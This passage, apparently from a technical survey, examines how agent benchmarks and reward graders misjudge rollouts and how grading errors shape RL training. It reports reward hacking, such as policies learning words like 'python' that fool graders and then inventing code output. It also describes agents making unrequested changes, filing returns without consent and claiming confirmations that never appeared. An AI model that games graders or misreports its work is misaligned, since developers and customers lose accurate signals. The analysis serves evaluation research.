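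What a judge is shown matters as much as what it is asked. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk, took correct rollouts and inserted one faulty step into each. Four of the fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters, shown only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the rollouts with these faults. It could not have detected the faults, because its input was identical to that from the correct rollouts, which it flagged just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it caught all the faults of these four types and flagged none of 100 correct rollouts.

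A recall figure for side effects means little without the false alarm rate on clean rollouts. Mohammadi's rollouts were also simpler than most real work, with a single inserted fault and a scripted correct procedure. Rosset and colleagues added a separate search for side effects to their judge, and it caught a less predictable side effect. A user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone, and the agent put the sensor in the shopping cart.

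### When the experts disagree

All these error rates treat human labels as correct. When Lù and colleagues had a second expert label one agent's WebArena rollouts, the two experts' success labels matched on 89.3% of them. If both experts make mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong on about 5.7% of rollouts, so even a perfect grader would appear to be wrong that often.

Some of the expert labels in *AgentRewardBench* look wrong. Rosset and colleagues drew 30 rollouts that the benchmark's experts had marked as successes, and their own expert judged eight of them (27%) to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and it opened a mattress listing with a phone screenshot. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. If it is near 27%, some of the "errors" in the 2025 comparison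 were correct verdicts.

The outside annotators who labelled the 106 rollouts for Rosset and colleagues worked in two stages. At first, they did not see the judge's verdict. Two people labelled each rollout, and they disagreed about the outcome of 22. The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each person chooses each label. Correcting for chance matters when successes are rare. With 17 successes in 106 rollouts, a grader that rejected every rollout would agree with the labels 84% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. The two annotators' kappa was 0.57.

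In the second stage, the annotators read the judge's verdict and reasons and could change their own labels. They changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. For instance, one agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters, and an annotator at first marked the run a success. The judge's reasons showed that a cheaper car was still visible in the results.

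That was a real mistake, and anyone could confirm it from the screenshot. Annotators may have made other changes more because the judge's explanations sounded confident, and we can't tell from the numbers how many changes were of each kind. The changes matter because Rosset and colleagues claim that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Against the annotators' first labels, the judge's kappa was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators, and it rejected 62% of the rollouts they had called successes. Against the labels they revised after reading the judge's reasoning, its kappa was 0.63, compared with 0.53 between annotators, so the claim holds only for the revised labels.

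More careful labelling can't settle every case, because people also disagree about what counts as success. Sun and colleagues had three annotators label each rollout, and two senior reviewers discussed those the annotators disagreed on. These disputed rollouts make up most of the hard set on which the average judge scored 52%. The labelling rules count a correct answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it through the software. A user who only wanted the answer might well be satisfied, and by that standard a judge that accepted the rollout would be correct. Whoever writes a state check must also decide what counts as success, including which spellings of Mount Hua to accept, before any agent runs.

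## What the final database does not show

In some τ-bench tasks, the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged, for example when a customer wants a refund for a non-refundable ticket. The answer key for such a task contains no calls that change data, so the target state matches the starting state, and r_action is 1 for any agent that changes nothing. If the key also has no required strings, r_output is 1 whatever the agent writes.

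Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested τ-bench with an agent that gives every customer an empty response. This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (7 of 115). An agent based on GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks. The empty-response agent also looks perfectly reliable because it passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^k on the airline tasks stays at 38% as k grows, while a real agent's falls.

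A second agent sent the customer all the data. It changed no records, so it passed the same tasks as the silent agent, and it also passed some whose required string was very short or appeared word for word in the database. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, passing one more airline task and four more retail tasks than the silent agent. In a real company, it would have shown each customer everyone else's records. Both agents fail Mei Davis's task because it requires a return.

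Zhu and colleagues recommend answers that an agent can't reach by guessing or by listing every possibility. They also want benchmarks to publish a trivial agent's score next to the real ones, so that readers can see how much of a score an agent could get without any skill. Publishing that score helps readers interpret a benchmark, but a training reward needs a different fix. The task author can require a string that the agent has to calculate, such as the total price of two bookings, or have a model judge read the refusal. The judge needs clear instructions. WebArena uses a model judge for tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that it accepted an empty reply.

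Dropping the check on the agent's messages, as Zhao and colleagues did, makes the problem worse. An agent can then earn a reward of 1 by staying silent on every task where the correct final database is the same as the starting one, even if the answer key lists strings that the customer needed to hear.

### Answer keys that are wrong or too narrow

In other tasks, the target state is wrong. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every τ-bench task by hand for *SABER*. They estimate that faults in the tasks limited scores to about 70% on the airline set and 92% on the retail set, so even an excellent agent would fail about 15 airline tasks and nine retail tasks.

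The worst keys contradict the company's own policy. The airline may give a customer a certificate for a delayed flight only after changing or cancelling the reservation. In one task the customer wants neither, but the key includes a $150 certificate, so an agent can get full reward only by breaking the policy and gets 0 for following it. In a second task about Mei Davis's order #W2890441, the key includes exchanging one of her items for the identical item, although exchanges must be for a different version of the product. Keys for an e-reader and a pair of boots have the same fault.

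Other keys describe an acceptable result but reject equally good ones. On one airline booking, the agent could register either no bags or three free ones, but the key allowed only no bags. In two retail tasks, either "ordered by mistake" or "no longer needed" would have been a fair reason to record for a customer's cancelled order, but the key accepted only one.

Vague instructions make this more common. Cuadron and colleagues judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions under-specified. In a typical case, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and only one leads to the target state. Zhu and colleagues had given τ-bench credit for having a unique final database in every task, so a careful audit can miss this fault.

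Running the answer key does not expose these errors, because the key itself produces the target state, so even a wrong key matches it. Someone has to read the failed rollouts and judge whether they should have failed.

Cuadron and colleagues released a corrected version called τ-bench Verified. It fixes the keys, accepts several lists of calls where more than one is valid, and adds detail to the instructions. They tested three models on both versions and averaged three runs:

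| Model | Airline, original | Airline, Verified | Retail, original | Retail, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 had the lowest score on the original airline tasks and the highest on the corrected ones. The original scores are close enough that chance could explain their order, but chance can't easily explain the 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3 on the corrected tasks. Some of the improvement comes from the clearer instructions, which make the tasks easier as well as making the grading fairer.

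There were fewer wrong verdicts than corrections. Cuadron and colleagues list 24 corrections for the airline tasks and 18 for the retail tasks. About eight of the retail corrections only allow independent calls in a different order, or change a lookup or a calculation. A comparison of final databases ignores these differences, so the old keys would still have given the right verdict. The other ten or so retail corrections are close to the nine lost tasks implied by a ceiling of 92%.

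*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), also reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks are faulty. It takes this figure from Cuadron and colleagues and uses only the other 26 tasks in its own tests. The reasons for excluding tasks include wrong passenger details, answer keys that break the policy, and travel dates that have already passed, which make the request impossible.

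Average scores on Princeton HAL's leaderboard are higher when the faulty tasks are excluded. The 13 agents on its *Benchmark* page average 44% on the full set, and the 13 agents it lists for the 26 clean tasks average 62%. If these are the same agents, they passed only about a quarter of the excluded tasks. Wrong answer keys would produce a gap like this, but the excluded tasks may also be harder.

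Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, has since corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks for the benchmark's third version, τ³-bench. Sierra drew on an audit by Amazon and on suggestions from users, including Anthropic. Future AGI's *tau bench explained* reports more than 75 fixes. The original task files are still available, with a warning that they have not been updated, so developers who train on them are using the old answer keys.

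### Correct work with something extra

An agent can do everything the user asked and also change something else. Abrich tested whether AppWorld and WorkArena would notice, using a method called mutation testing. Programmers normally use it to test a test suite, by planting faults in working code and counting how many the suite catches. Abrich planted faults in correct runs instead:

1. Take the benchmark's reference solution and edit it by hand, either by leaving out or altering some of the work or by adding an unrequested change.
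2. Run the edited version from a fresh start, using only actions that an agent could take.
3. Before grading, use a separate program to examine the data and confirm what the edit did.
4. Run the benchmark's own grader. A pass is a confirmed false positive only if the separate program found a wrong result.

The third step is necessary because an edit may have no effect. For instance, if an app ignores a repeated request, the grader is right to pass the run.

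| Planted fault | Benchmark | Runs graded | Rejected | Confirmed false positives | Other passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 0 | 9 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

The nine other passes in WorkArena were harmless because the field that Abrich left out already had the right value by default. In the 33 passes in AppWorld, repeating the last call wrote nothing more to the database that the separate program could detect.

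The six AppWorld false positives come from two task templates with three tasks each. In the work-dinner template, the tests use the recipient to match each new request to an expected share, so two identical requests to one person look like a single request. The other template asks the agent to add songs to a queue, and its tests pass an agent that adds the last song twice.

Abrich repaired both templates by adding one assertion to each. The first requires exactly one new payment request for every coworker who still owes money, and the second requires the queue to grow by exactly the number of songs requested. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed the 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had accepted. In one of those 13, the agent had started playing music without being asked. The original tests missed this, and so do the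 repaired ones, because the added assertions only count payment requests and queued songs.

#### Why the reward ignores the duplicate

Three published training methods calculate AppWorld rewards entirely from test results. Pu and colleagues used one of them to train a model on 90 tasks. AppWorld's set of 90 training tasks includes all three work-dinner tasks. A run with a duplicate request passes the same tests as a clean run, so any formula based on test results gives both the same reward.

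Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two send the right requests, one sends the right requests plus a duplicate, and five fail. The three that pass each get an advantage of +1.29. Training makes all three more likely and the failures less likely, but it does not favour the two runs without a duplicate over the one with it. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero, so training on them does not teach an agent that already sends duplicates to stop.

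Agents do repeat such calls without prompting from a tester. Among 249 runs in AppWorld's published 2024 results that created a payment request, Abrich found 29 that made the same call twice, and six of these left two identical requests in the database. An agent may repeat a call because it could not tell whether the first one worked. All 29 runs failed for one reason or another, so none of the 89 passes went undeservedly to a run that repeated the call. However, these runs were on other tasks, and some of the tests for those tasks do count payment requests.

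#### A warning that disappears

WorkArena checks for extra changes but can miss them. When an agent fills in a form, the grader compares the requested fields with the saved record. For all other fields, it relies on a script in the web page that sets a flag if the agent edits one. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the grader reads it.

Abrich filled in one extra field in each of 36 runs and called the grader once, after submission. All 36 passed, although every saved record contained the extra value. BrowserGym, the software that runs WorkArena, normally calls the grader after every step, so Abrich also tested 12 fields that way. When the agent filled in the extra field first, the grader caught it every time. When the agent filled it in last, the grader caught the extra value in all four drop-down menus but gave full reward for all eight text and reference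 fields.

The likely cause is that browsers report a change to a drop-down menu as soon as the user picks an option, but report a change to a text box only when the user moves to something else. If the text box comes last, the agent next clicks the submit button, and loading the new page erases the flag. When Abrich stored the flag outside the page, the grader rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

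#### Why these counts are not error rates

Neither "six of six" nor "36 of 36" estimates how often these graders reward a bad run, because Abrich read the graders' code before writing the edits and so knew where to look. Runs from the same template also tend to get the same verdict, so the six AppWorld passes are closer to two observations than to six. The 36 WorkArena runs cover 12 fields on two types of form. Another 48 planned comparisons produced no usable result, mostly because of a problem with serial numbers or a chosen field that the agent couldn't edit.

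Estimating a rate would require inspecting every change made in a random sample of real agents' passing runs. Abrich, who heads a company that develops tools for checking automated actions, did not do this and did not train an agent to see whether it would find either gap. The audit does show that a grader can check the requested work strictly and still miss extra changes. Abrich cites a separate test that altered final databases directly. The graders of three benchmarks rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed all changed data outside the task.

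### Conduct that leaves no record

Even a perfect comparison of every stored row misses some misconduct, such as an agent filing Mei Davis's return without her confirmation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) used the tool AgentPex to find places where agents broke procedure in τ²-bench runs that had earned full reward. In Claude's runs, 449 of the 723 violations it found were messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call, which the agent's instructions forbid. Many of these are probably harmless, but an agent that asks "Shall I go ahead?" and files the return in the same message gives the customer no chance to answer.

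If consent were recorded as data, a program could check it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested a system that looks for policy violations in the records agents produce. It detected 63.6% of violations from the usual records, and 79.8% when agents also produced structured entries for events that matter to the policy. Most of the missing information concerned what the user had authorised. For Mei Davis, an entry could name the order, the bottle and the refund card, and the program could check that it was made before the return. The customer should create the entry, for example by pressing a button, because an agent that doesn't ask for her consent could also write a false entry.

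Where there is no such entry, someone has to read the transcript. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a procedure. The reader lists every call that changed data and compares each one with the policy, including any checks or confirmations the policy requires. If the agent broke a rule, the reader then decides whether it gave in to pressure from the customer or made a mistake.

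Reading private data also leaves the rows unchanged. An agent might open a stranger's orders, or discuss an order with someone whose identity it has not verified. Rabanser and colleagues had a model read whole τ-bench transcripts to look for missing identity checks, unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, and cases where a customer talked the agent out of following the policy. On the clean airline tasks, between 67% and 99% of each agent's runs had no violation. Those figures include failed runs, so they don't show how many runs with violations a database check would have rewarded.

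An agent can also affect things outside the database that the grader compares. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a "Pay" button, reported a confirmation message that had never appeared, and then added events to a calendar using reservation details it had never seen. A grader that checked only the calendar would find the expected kind of entry. If an agent emails a customer's address to an outsider, the tables it was working on may not record this. A program can check outgoing messages and web requests only if the environment records them.

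The final database also does not show changes that an agent made and then reversed. In one τ-bench retail task, the correct run changes a customer's default address to one in New York, updates a pending order, and then restores the old default. An agent that updates only the order leaves the same final database. An agent that updates the order but also temporarily changes an unrelated customer's address would leave the same database too, even though a parcel might have gone to the wrong address in the meantime.

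### Taking a snapshot after every call

State-Verified Reinforcement Learning takes a snapshot of the database after every call, which can reveal a change that the agent later reversed. For example, an agent might delete a reminder on its third call and create an identical one, with the same key, on its fifth. The first and last snapshots would match, but the snapshot after the third call would lack the reminder.

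This works only if the agent can't make and reverse a change within one call. In AppWorld, a single block of the agent's code can send many requests to the apps. For each table, AppWorld keeps a counter that goes up whenever the software adds, changes or removes a row. Because the counter never goes down, it would show that the agent had written something, but not what.

Snapshots don't show whether someone consented, what the agent read, or which messages left the system, and WorkArena shows that even frequent checks can come at the wrong moment. Checking snapshots can also penalise legitimate work. In the address task, a rule against any unrequested intermediate change would reject the correct run unless the task's author had listed the temporary address as permitted. The rule would also fail an agent that notices and repairs its own mistake. That may be right if the mistake sent a payment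 request to someone's phone, but it seems harsh for a misspelt draft that nobody saw.

### How strict a check should be

The same choice arises with the final database. A closed-world rule would have caught the duplicate payment request, the extra form fields and the unwanted music. It would also reject a booking with three free bags if the author had expected none.

Listing several target states permits variation, but the list grows quickly. If a customer cancels three orders and either of two reasons is acceptable for each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 correct final databases. Assertions about the individual changes (the state diff) need only one condition per order, that the reason is one of the two, so they are usually easier to maintain than complete copies of the database.

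So far, strict targets have caused more measured harm than missing side-effect checks. At least five of the τ-bench corrections concern answer keys that rejected a valid result, and half of the instructions were vague enough that a sensible agent might miss the single target. In AppWorld's published results, no passing run repeated a payment request. But the AppWorld results come from 2024 agents, and nobody has measured how side effects change when a policy is trained for a long time on tests that don't check for them.

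Abrich suggests a compromise in which an unexpected change reduces the agent's reward instead of removing it entirely. The effect of this penalty depends on the other runs in the group. Suppose the penalty is 0.2, and a group of eight contains four clean successes with a reward of 1, one success with an extra change and a reward of 0.8, and three failures with a reward of 0. GRPO gives the run with the extra change an advantage of +0.43, against +0.85 for a clean success, so training still encourages it, but less. If the other seven runs are all clean successes, the same run gets −2.65, exactly as it would with a reward of 0. Once a policy almost always succeeds at a task, a small penalty for a harmless variation can therefore have the same effect as giving it no reward, unless the developer turns off GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

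Even with a penalty, the author must decide which changes are harmless, and that takes knowledge of the software as well as the task. For example, AppWorld creates a notification with each payment request, so a rule that rejected the notification would fail every correct run that requests a payment.

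## What grading errors do to training

Grading errors do more harm to training when they follow a pattern that the policy can learn to produce. A grader that rewards one failure in five at random may barely affect the trained policy, but one that starts with fewer false positives can ruin it if those errors follow such a pattern. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and coding, where researchers can check the true result and add errors on purpose.

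### How much signal random errors leave

Let "truth" be 1 if a rollout succeeded and 0 if it failed. Write ρ⁺ for the grader's false-positive rate and ρ⁻ for its false-negative rate. A failure earns a reward of 1 with probability ρ⁺, so its expected reward is ρ⁺. A success earns 1 unless the grader rejects it, so its expected reward is 1 − ρ⁻. One formula covers both cases:

E[reward | truth] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × truth

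If a share s of the rollouts really succeeded, the mean reward is on average ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × s. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, which leaves

E[reward | truth] − mean = J × (truth − s), where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With a perfect grader, only truth − s would remain. The separate term ρ⁺ disappears because it raises every rollout's expected reward equally, so it favours none of them. The factor J (Youden's index) is recall minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a grader that rewards failures more often than successes.

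The derivation Gupta and Joshi set out assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the rollout succeeded, not on the task or on anything the agent wrote. Using one value of J for a whole training run also requires the error rates to stay fixed as the policy changes, and they may not. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. The formula also describes averages, and a single group of eight can be far from the average.

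GRPO's second step divides by the standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues showed in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) that after this step, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the grader actually gives. Grading errors change σ as well as J, so the harm they do depends on how often the policy succeeds.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues tested two graders on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, so J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. A model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. The table shows the gap between the average advantages of successes and failures, calculated for large groups, as a share of the gap a perfect grader would produce.

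| | Rule-based checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before dividing by σ | 90% | 50% |
| After dividing, policy succeeds 10% of the time | 94% | 31% |
| After dividing, policy succeeds 50% of the time | 90% | 51% |
| After dividing, policy succeeds 90% of the time | 68% | 37% |

When the policy succeeds one time in ten, the judge rewards about 30 failures and 8 successes in every 100 rollouts. The extra rewards raise σ, which shrinks every advantage. False negatives have the same effect when nearly every rollout succeeds.

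These error rates are for short mathematical answers, not agent tasks, so they don't show that programs give agents a better signal than judges do. On the 1,106 web rollouts that experts labelled for AgentRewardBench, J is about 0.52 for the official rules and 0.70 for the GPT-4o judge. The judge did better here, unlike in mathematics, because the rules rejected so many successes. The desktop scripts that Cui and colleagues audited rewarded no failures and accepted about 86% of successes, so their J is about 0.86.

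### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad and colleagues asked whether random errors change where training ends up or only how long it takes. They sorted a policy's possible answers into good and bad ones and worked out how the probability p of a bad answer changes under GRPO. In the simplest case, with learning rate η,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Every factor on the right except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. Bad answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, nothing pushes the policy either way. Two graders with different positive values of J should therefore lead to the same final policy at different speeds.

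Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit test results. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
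| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted well whether the model would improve or get worse. The model improved even when the grader rejected 70% of correct programs, and it lost nearly all its ability when J was only slightly negative. But the runs with noisy rewards ended below the run with clean rewards, and they stopped after two passes through the problems, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught up with more training.

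Other work suggests they might not. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics and tried to make up for noisy rewards with more rollouts per problem. The gap in accuracy remained, and each increase in rollouts helped less than the one before. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) includes a proof that training on corrupted rewards converges to a strictly worse policy. Gupta and Joshi report that randomly flipping rewards in its experiments lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

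Gupta and Joshi think both theories can be right because the training settings differ. The experiments with the large losses used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Rad and colleagues left that penalty out of their experiments, but their equations show that it makes the policy settle where the penalty balances the reward. A weaker signal leaves that point closer to the starting model, and more training then can't close the gap.

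Results also differ on which random error is more harmful. In the two runs with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same at lower error rates: average accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 48.4% to 46.8% with 10% false positives and to 47.8% with 10% false negatives. The study of grade-school problems found that false negatives did more harm. Dividing by σ could produce either result, since it makes false positives more harmful when the policy usually fails and false negatives more harmful when it usually succeeds. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

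In one experiment, a model collapsed when the theory predicted only slower learning. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on a fixed share of mathematics questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and right answers did not. With 40% of the questions reversed, J averages 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where J averages 0.4. This was not an exact test of the theory, because Lv and colleagues used PPO instead of GRPO and reversed whole questions instead of individual rewards. Still, a developer who measures a J well above zero before training can't treat it as a guarantee against collapse.

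### One rewarded word

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. Random errors occur by chance, at a rate that depends only on whether the response is actually correct. Systematic errors depend on the task or on features of the response, such as its format or a particular word. The policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so their rate can change during training.

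The researchers trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with four attempts per problem. A program compared the responses with the correct answers, and the researchers added one kind of error to its verdicts in each run. In two settings, the program rewarded any response that contained a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong. Before training, accuracy was about 21% for Qwen3-1.7B and about 16% for OLMo3-7B.

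| Error added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Rewards 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rewards answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
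| Rewards any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then work through the sum much as before. Soon almost every response earned the reward, so responses in the same group received the same score and learning stalled. The models ended up better than at the start but well short of models trained with clean rewards.

With "python", they learned to answer by writing code for the sum, which was never run, and then inventing its output. One response gave −33.054 for the sum above, where the correct answer is 79.637. The reward made such responses more common until they had replaced the step-by-step arithmetic that gave right answers.

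No one could have predicted this from J. The faulty grader still rewarded every right answer, so its false-negative rate was zero and J was 1 − ρ⁺, which can't fall below zero. By the formula for random errors, the share of wrong answers should therefore never have grown. The formula fails here because the chance of a grading error depended on the response, which the policy controls.

A lower error rate did not always make the grader safer, either. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, instead of both, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. But training ended with worse results, especially for OLMo, apparently because the rewards pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

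Systematic false negatives did much less harm. In one test, the grader rejected every response in English, so almost no right answer earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. OLMo learned to fool the language detector by repeating certain English words. Training took longer, but both models learned to avoid the error without losing accuracy. This works only if the policy can produce some response that the grader accepts. If a grader rejects everything in a subject, the policy can learn nothing about it.

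### When a policy exploits an error

An exploitable error is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. Whether the policy learns to do so depends on how often its responses already trigger the error and how much more reward those responses receive than its others.

The grader can't reward a trigger that the policy never produces. When Egashira and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned version of an older Qwen model, the "python" error did no damage because that model never wrote the word during training.

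The gain depends on the grader's other verdicts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, express the expected push towards a pattern as

frequency × (a − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

A pattern becomes more common only if the grader accepts a larger share of the responses that contain it (a) than of all the policy's responses (q). In one run, the judge accepted 30% of responses with a fake system message, but it also accepted 26% of all responses, and the policy did not learn the pattern.

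Egashira and colleagues also found that when the grader rewarded "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit it and training went almost as well as with clean rewards. This may be because a trigger that is rewarded half the time stops being worthwhile once ordinary answers succeed more often than that.

Lyu and colleagues tested the prediction on real judges of mathematics answers, using 14 patterns known to fool judges, such as an answer consisting of a single brace. Their starting model produced these patterns in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, too few for training to reinforce, so they first fine-tuned it on examples containing the patterns at chosen rates. They then ranked the patterns by the simpler product of frequency and acceptance rate. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest product. In only six of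 those runs was this also the pattern that the judge accepted most often.

The policy exploited the judges only on hard problems. Few responses in the groups for those problems earned a reward, so dividing by the standard deviation gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems. A developer who tests a grader on easy tasks may therefore miss the errors that most affect training.

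The formula of Lyu and colleagues indicates whether a policy will pick up a trigger, but not what will then happen to its real performance. For that, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage: the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would receive from a perfect grader. If these responses are usually better than the rest, it is positive. They trained separate models with different three-word phrases as the trigger, including these four:

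| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the instructions, and a model rewarded for using it learned to repeat the instructions without ever giving an answer. "To the result" usually appears in correct working, so rewarding it only stalled learning. "Let me verify" was rarer and tended to appear with worse answers. The model rewarded for that phrase learned the arithmetic before the phrase could become common, and stopped using it.

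### Errors in state checks and in judges

A missing database assertion is a systematic error. AppWorld's tests for the work-dinner task miss a duplicate payment request in every rollout, so repeated grading would not expose it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows how regular such errors are in programs that check tool calls. A deliberately weak checker that looked only for the required fields accepted 87% of 500 wrong calls. Adding a check of the tool's name reduced this to 75%, adding a check of the argument values reduced it to 37%, and further checks for extra fields, duplicate fields and stray text reduced it to zero. Each missing check had let through a recognisable type of wrong call. Within two tries, a simple search found a rewarded wrong call in 98 of 100 trials.

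An agent doesn't necessarily gain from such a gap. A duplicate payment request earns it no extra reward. Unchecked behaviour can spread at the expense of correct work only if it makes a reward more likely. Skipping Mei Davis's confirmation might do so, because each exchange is another chance for the conversation to go wrong before the agent files the return.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) offers some evidence that gaps in grading programs can stay harmless. It studies coding problems whose unit tests accept some wrong solutions. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gaps raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 steps. A wrong solution that passes one problem's tests usually doesn't help with the next problem, so the policy had no general trick to learn.

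A judge's bias toward a phrase is also systematic, and the same phrase may work on many tasks. Suppose a judge tends to accept "I have checked the record and the return is complete" even when no tool result supports it. The policy could earn rewards with similar sentences on cancellations, bookings and refunds, including tasks it can't do. It would gain most on the tasks it can't do, because few of its other rollouts there earn any reward. Some flaws in checking programs are just as general. WorkArena's form check loses its warning when a new page loads, so an agent could benefit from this on many different forms.

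A judge's random inconsistency is less dangerous. When Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated gradings, a single verdict differed from the judge's majority verdict about 3% to 7% of the time. If those differences were equally likely in both directions and unrelated to the content, J would be between 0.86 and 0.94. They are probably not quite random, since verdicts vary most on borderline rollouts, but the policy can't rely on an error in its favor.

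Even so, random flips of individual verdicts seem to do more harm than flips that affect a whole group. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run. This is probably because the rewards in a group of failures stay equal if the grader flips them all, while a single flip gives one failure a large advantage.

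A τ-bench answer key that accepts only one of two valid cancellation reasons produces systematic false negatives. The agent can learn to give the accepted reason, as Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and this does the customer little harm. The key that requires a $150 certificate against the airline's policy is worse, because it rewards the agent for breaking the policy and penalizes it for following the policy, which makes J negative for that task.

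### Correcting the reward

If the errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct for them by using the adjusted reward (reward − ρ⁺) ÷ J, which has the same average as the true reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) builds on this idea, treating the verdicts of a judge that looks at screenshots as a noisy version of the truth. With GRPO, the developer must correct the advantages instead of the rewards, because GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the group standard deviation, which cancels the adjustment.

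The correction also does nothing about a trigger that the policy has learned to produce. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested it against one. A developer can't rely on the training reward to notice the trigger, because the reward rises whether the policy is learning the task or the error. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, showed that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the failures a grader accepts. Their remedy uses audits, in which someone checks whether a sample of responses is actually correct. This audit-based correction makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely, if it is strong enough to outweigh the grader's rewards.

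Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect grader on every tenth training step prevented most of the stalling. With the "python" trigger, the models still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the perfect grader on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty grader then rewarded every response, so only the perfect grader still influenced training.

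## What agents learn to exploit

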